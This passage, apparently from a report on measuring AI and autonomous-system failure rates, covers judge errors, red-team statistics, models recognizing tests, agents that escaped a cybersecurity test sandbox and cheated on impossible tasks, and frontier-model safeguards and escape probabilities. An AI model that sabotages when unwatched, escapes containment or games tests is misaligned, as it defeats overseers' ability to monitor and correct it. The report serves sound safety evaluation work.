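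A tester who knows m and f can solve the formula for π, but a small uncertainty in f makes the result too imprecise to use. If f is between 0.5 and 1.5 in 10,000, the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to 6.6 per 100,000. People can instead review every flagged answer, which removes the false alarms but doesn't find the missed failures. Finding those requires reading unflagged answers, and in this example only one in a million of them contains a failure.

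A judge's findings can all be false alarms. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The judge flagged a small share of the sessions as sabotage. People reviewed a subset of the flagged sessions, and every flag they checked was false.

Judge error can also make the OpenAI forecasts look more accurate than they are, because the same judge labeled the simulated and the real replies. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 10 harmless replies per 100,000 and misses no misbehavior. If the true rate rises from 1 to 5 per 100,000, the measured rate rises only from 11 to 15. A forecast of 11 would look accurate to within a factor of 1.4, even though the behavior became five times as common.

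For some behaviors, the judge also relies on the model's written reasoning, for example to tell a lie from a mistake. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about potential misbehavior. If this raised the share of true failures that the judge misses from 10% to 55%, the measured rate of true failures would halve even if the model behaved as before.

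### What a clean red-team test proves

*Red-teaming* means trying to make a model misbehave, often with a fixed set of harmful requests. One widely used set, AdvBench, has 520 requests. Kaur calculates how much a test with no failures should change an observer's beliefs. Suppose the observer thinks the model is equally likely to fail on 1% or 0.5% of such requests. If the model then passes all of AdvBench, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to 44%.

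The same test set can therefore provide strong evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. A model that fails on 1 request in 1,000 has a 59% chance of completing AdvBench without a failure, and one that fails on 1 in 10,000 has a 95% chance. Near-duplicate requests weaken the evidence further because, like successive video frames, they add little new information.

Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur examined eight test sets and assumed that a new model halves a 1% failure rate. The probability of detecting this improvement ranged from 15% to 59%. A tester would need almost 3,700 requests for each model to detect it 80% of the time.

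Skilled attackers can provide much better evidence than a fixed list. Suppose a red team can break 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the team could also break 85% of acceptable models, the odds would fall by only a third. A red team's success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the team has also attacked models already known to be dangerous or acceptable, and laboratories rarely report such results. If an attacker sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, they count as one attempt.

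Benchmark requests also differ from what people normally ask. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the benchmark requests had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.06 to the real queries. This is expected, because the benchmarks consist of harmful requests and most users don't make any, but it means that a failure rate on a benchmark can't be used to predict the failure rate in ordinary use. Real attackers' requests might resemble the benchmarks closely, but the comparison didn't test this. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests that could be used to check.

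### Models that recognize the test

Even a large test on the right topics can give the wrong rate if the model detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of 1,000 cases when it detects no signs of a test, and never when it detects them. If it detects them in 99% of test cases and 5% of real ones, the measured rate will be 1 in 100,000, while the real rate is 95 in 100,000. These signs are part of the input, so test inputs and real inputs come from different distributions.

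Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. In every group of conventional tests, it classified at least 98.9% of the sessions as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Replaying conversations is therefore a good way to keep a model from recognizing tests of ordinary chat, but it can't produce situations that haven't yet occurred, such as an agent with the opportunity to sabotage a safety project.

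The UK AI Security Institute built such situations by having one model simulate the users and the computer system around the model under test. Souly and colleagues separate two reasons why a model might become suspicious. The surroundings may look artificial, for example because a tool returns an implausible file, or the task itself may be unusual. When they gave the models everyday programming tasks in simulated surroundings, the best model could tell these from real sessions 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models recognized the sabotage tasks as tests much more reliably, often because the stakes were high.

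In these tests, a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned in 17% of sessions that it might be in a test when it reasoned in writing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning. They found no sabotage by any model, although a model that sabotages only when it is confident that nobody is watching might have produced the same result.

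A simulated test can still be representative when the task itself makes the agent suspect a test, because an agent doing the same work in a real laboratory might suspect one just as often. Nobody can check this before such agents are in use.

More realistic tests are the main response to the problem. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) have the simulating model draft several versions of each step. A copy of the model under test criticizes them and picks the most realistic one. The researchers then asked the tested model whether a simulated session or a real one looked more like real use. The share of comparisons won by the simulated session rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Indistinguishable sessions would win 50%, so these tests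 are still easy to recognize.

Making the tests more realistic also changed the misbehavior. Judges rated the behavior of three of the four models as more worrying in the more realistic tests, and that of GPT-5.5 as less worrying. An unrealistic test can therefore understate or overstate a problem, so a tester can't correct for this by adding a fixed safety margin.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) starts from a real coding session, cuts it off partway and lets a simulator continue it toward a chosen situation. In one such situation, the agent's password fails and a colleague's working password is in a nearby file. A judge found the continued sessions more realistic than other real sessions 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions. In five of 900 tests, the models expressed uncertainty about whether the situation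 was real. They never said outright that it was a test.

Each test measures a failure rate for one situation, and these rates ranged from 1% to 94% depending on the situation and the model. To forecast a rate in use, a developer also has to know how often the situation arises, which has to come from records of real use. For example, if tests show that a model uses a colleague's password 6% of the time when it is within reach, and records show that this situation arises in 1 of 10,000 sessions, the forecast is 6 misuses per million sessions.

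### The incidents a forecast would have missed

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In the best-known case, models in a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and reached the internet. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). They got into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and into customers' systems at other companies. In another case, agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding wiki, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

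Replaying ChatGPT conversations would not have predicted the escape, because it happened during a test, not in a conversation with a user. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the companies largely blamed operational mistakes that gave agents access to the internet, and very hard or impossible tasks that led the agents to cheat. A replayed chat contains neither condition. Simulated coding sessions come closer, but a simulator that imitates the tools' normal responses is unlikely to reproduce a security hole that nobody has noticed.

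Such incidents may also be too rare to appear in a simulation. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agent sessions produced the 19 cases. If there were 100 million sessions, a simulation of 120,000 would have about a 2% chance of including at least one incident. The 15,000 wiki edits could count as 15,000 failures or as one, and since one mistake can affect thousands of sessions at once, the incidents wouldn't be spread evenly.

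Dividing the 19 cases by the number of sessions would not give a failure rate, because the cases include only what OpenAI noticed and chose to publish. Engadget reports that the company initially did not disclose the wiki incident because it resembled others it had already disclosed. OpenAI rated two of the four cases published in October as critical, and Forlini notes that it did not discover or disclose them until months later. A check of the forecasts soon after release would probably have missed them too.

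A developer could still estimate part of the risk by dividing an escape into steps, as in multilevel splitting:

P(escape) = P(impossible task) · P(agent looks for a way around it) · P(a way out is open),

where each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. Tests like Lim and Neo's can measure the second factor. Suppose that 1 task in 100 is impossible, that the agent looks for a way around 1 in 10 of these, and that a way out is open 1 time in 10,000. The agent then escapes in 1 of 10 million sessions. If an engineer accidentally leaves the network open for a day, the last factor becomes 1, and on that day the same agent escapes in 1 of 1,000 sessions.

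## What evidence do regulators and developers accept today?

Regulators rarely approve a learned system because of a bound on its failure rate. They more often expect a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. That evidence includes test results, the design, the development process and the plans for monitoring. Robotaxis have the largest body of statistical evidence, but companies collected most of it after the cars began carrying passengers.

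### The written envelope for driving

A driverless car's operational design domain is a written description of the roads, speeds, weather and times of day its maker designed it for. A company that wants a deployment permit in California must describe this domain and certify that the car can't drive itself outside it. The description normally specifies which conditions may occur, but not how often, so it doesn't determine a failure rate.

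The car also has to detect when it leaves its domain. It can identify a forbidden road from a map, but the National Academies point out that detecting fog may require a learned component that makes errors. If fog forms on 1% of trips and the car fails to recognize it on 5% of those, the car will drive outside its domain on 1 trip in 2,000.

Three standards guide the rest of the argument. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a detector works as designed but misses a pedestrian in glare. Engineers classify driving situations as known or unknown, and as safe or hazardous. They reduce known hazards by redesign and search for unknown ones by testing. The developer then sets a criterion for the remaining risk, which the standard does not specify, and derives a validation target from it, such as a number of test miles. The developer can use the formula for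 tests without a failure at this step.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components in road vehicles, including their requirements, training data and test data. The standard leaves numerical values to a separate safety analysis, as in Hawkins's stop-sign example.

UL 4600 covers the safety case for the whole vehicle, in which evidence and reasoning must support every claim. It calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds in service. For example, if the safety case claims that the detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000, the company has to keep measuring the miss rate on the road and revise the argument if the rate is higher. The standard does not set a maximum failure rate.

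The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles come closer to setting a numerical bound. Makers again choose their own criteria, but a footnote gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative value. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence from driving data alone, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles an hour.

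A much shorter test can still expose a bad system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third-party driving test and tries it on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, in simulation and on a test track. The program had 6 of the 14 required skills and crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. At that rate, a 1,000-mile test has a 95% chance of at least one crash. But a car that completed the same test without a crash might still crash hundreds of times as often as a human driver.

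### The robotaxi record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
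| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

(Some of the counts follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals treat the human rate as exact and allow only for chance in Waymo's own count.)

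These intervals are narrow enough to rule out luck, so the main doubts are about the comparison group. Waymo weights the human crash rates by where its cars drive, much as weighted conformal prediction reweights calibration examples. Waymo can't adjust for time of day in the same way, because the human mileage data are annual averages. The comparison covers surface streets in cities with little snow, so it provides no direct evidence about freeways or icy roads.

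Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury figure on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall to about 696 and the reduction to 74%, which is still large. The figure for serious injuries is more sensitive to missing reports. Waymo uses police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get one. Three more serious cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

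The human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes an insurance comparison in which Waymo, over 25.3 million miles, had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars, so old cars seem to explain little of the difference. Nobody has made the same comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because there are no records of how many miles they drive.

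The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be between about 59% and 75%. The judgments about reporting add uncertainty, but the advantage would disappear only if about 200 crashes had counted instead of 64. By city, the result ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

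IIHS also criticized the federal reporting system. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all companies, which can't show whether any company's vehicles crash less often than human drivers do.

Even Waymo's record of 271.3 million miles is too short to show yet that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, although the decline in serious injuries makes this likely. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison, but any fatal crashes would be among its three most serious ones. If none of the three was fatal, the 95% upper bound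 would be about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national death rate. If all three were fatal, it would be about 2.9.

The record also combines many software versions, and a new version could be worse than the average of the old ones. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether to release a version, and afterward uses the crash record to check that process. The overall 82% reduction in injury crashes is also a poor forecast for the next city. The reduction was 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because human drivers crash far more often in San Francisco.

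### Generalization bounds in aviation

Aviation regulators set numerical limits for whole systems, such as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but not for conventional software. The usual software standard, DO-178C, requires more rigorous development and testing when a failure would be more severe. This is consistent with Littlewood and Strigini's conclusion that nobody could demonstrate such low failure rates by testing.

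The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes further for machine learning. Under its 2024 guidance, an applicant defines an operational design domain for the learned component itself, with parameters such as distance to the runway, visibility and sun angle. The applicant must then show that the data are complete (they cover this domain) and representative (conditions occur in them about as often as in use). The two goals conflict for rare conditions. If 1 landing in 1,000 is on a snowy runway, a representative set of 100,000 landings contains about 100 of them. Even with no failures among those 100, the upper bound on the failure rate in snow is about 3%. An applicant who needs a tighter bound has to collect extra snowy landings and then correct for their higher frequency in the data.

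EASA also expects a *generalization bound*, an upper limit on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on the examples used to develop or test it. Classical bounds add a penalty to the training error that grows with the network's complexity. For large networks, the result is often above 100%, which is true but useless. A bound based on n independent test examples avoids this penalty. With confidence 1 − δ,

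true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the added term is 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.01 points would take about 150 million images. If the network makes no mistakes in the test, the formula for that case bounds the error at 1 in 10,000 with only 30,000 images. Both bounds hold only for the distribution that supplied the test images, so EASA's requirements for the data matter as much as the formula.

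EASA's guidance is not binding, and in November 2025 the agency proposed turning it into formal specifications. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying aircraft products that contain machine learning. It was still a draft in 2025. Its first version covers only models that finish learning before they enter service, which avoids the problem of a certified component changing in flight.

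### A sepsis alarm at a new hospital

A widely used program from the medical records company Epic estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported that a patient with sepsis scored higher than one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested the program on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found that the figure was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. At the threshold they examined, the program missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

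Some of this gap may exist because Wong and colleagues defined sepsis differently from Epic. But a hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have had no warning of either problem. Hospitals used the program as clinical software, though the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not reviewed it.

For AI products it reviews, the FDA now puts more weight on what happens after release. Its January 2025 draft guidance encourages makers to include a plan for monitoring performance in use. The FDA can also approve planned updates in advance if makers describe each change, how they will test it and what result it must achieve.

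Monitoring works well for a problem as large as the one in Michigan. About 50 confirmed cases are enough to distinguish a detection rate of 60% from one of 33%, and doctors diagnose sepsis anyway, so labeling the cases takes little extra work. A decline from 60% to 55% would take well over a thousand cases to detect reliably.

### What the National Academies found missing

According to the National Academies study, which describes the field as of the end of 2024, the best vision program classified 97% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard benchmark, while safety-critical systems commonly need an error rate of one in a billion. The study concludes that existing machine learning methods alone can't close this gap, so engineers have to build systems that stay safe when a learned component fails. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is per image and the second is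 usually per hour of operation. But the conclusion still holds, because combining images or sensors doesn't remove the errors they share.

The study calls for learned components with four abilities that current ones lack or only partly have. A component should report how uncertain it is about each input, detect inputs outside its competence, stay accurate under a known range of disturbances, and let engineers trace an error to its cause. Haralick, who wanted algorithms to report when their results were unreliable, would have recognized the first three.

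The study's research agenda has ten items, ranging from tools for specifying training data to proofs about large networks. Existing proof methods work on small networks and small images, and the National Academies consider it infeasible to scale them up to give meaningful guarantees for large language models. They also found little research on evaluating learned systems in operation.

The most relevant proposal for statistical guarantees is to replace a single test distribution with a catalog of scenarios, such as a right turn across a crosswalk in rain. Engineers would set an error limit for each scenario based on the harm an error could cause. If a detector's miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000 in every scenario, it is at most 1 in 10,000 under any mix of them, so the guarantee still holds if it rains more or less often. But testing 100 scenarios takes about 3 million trials without a failure,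 compared with 30,000 for a single distribution, and somewhat more for 95% confidence in all the limits at once. The guarantee can still fail if conditions change within a scenario or a new scenario appears.

The National Academies list as an open question whether engineers can analyze a task in advance and bound the distribution shift a system will meet. Without such a bound, engineers have no justified limit to enter into the formulas for limited shifts.

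### Safety cases for frontier models

OpenAI is working toward safety cases for its most capable models. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behavior emerges at each level of capability. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigations.

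OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards for three stages. OpenAI isolates models during research, tests whether they behave as intended and monitors them closely while staff use them, and protects against misuse after public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), models are trained without an internet connection, and the job stops automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet. For research jobs, a central order can stop a model's output within 35 seconds.

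The 35 seconds is a bound on response time, which limits the damage from a failure once someone has noticed it. To calculate how much this bound reduces the overall risk, an engineer would also need the monitor's misdetection rate, measured on models that act to evade the monitor.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company plans to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers risks of severe harm, including incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These numbers set a minimum size for the harm but no limit on its probability. The framework sorts models into tiers by what they can do. A model is in the highest tier for cyberattacks, for example, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

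OpenAI uses test results, expert attacks and a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a tier. If it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as if it has. This is cautious in the same way as using an upper confidence bound, but OpenAI doesn't state a confidence level. The company also estimates the probability of harm for several kinds of risk, but its rules for accepting the remaining risk don't set a maximum probability.

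Capability tiers make sense when failures would be too rare and too severe to count. They work less well for the risk that a model escapes human control, because a model in the second of the three tiers for this risk can reliably evade detection in many kinds of tests. The tests meant to place models in that tier are therefore least reliable for the models that belong there.

The laws now in force do not require a numerical failure bound. California's act requires large developers to publish how they set capability thresholds, assess catastrophic risks and reduce them, but lets them choose the thresholds. The European code calls for companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can express the estimates in words. Developers could voluntarily add measured rates, such as OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations, but those forecasts cover common misbehavior in chats,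 not catastrophes.

Independent assessors might eventually demand more evidence. OpenAI supports two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. It also wants mandatory national rules in the United States, but these would be based on capabilities, so a developer could comply without stating how often its model fails.
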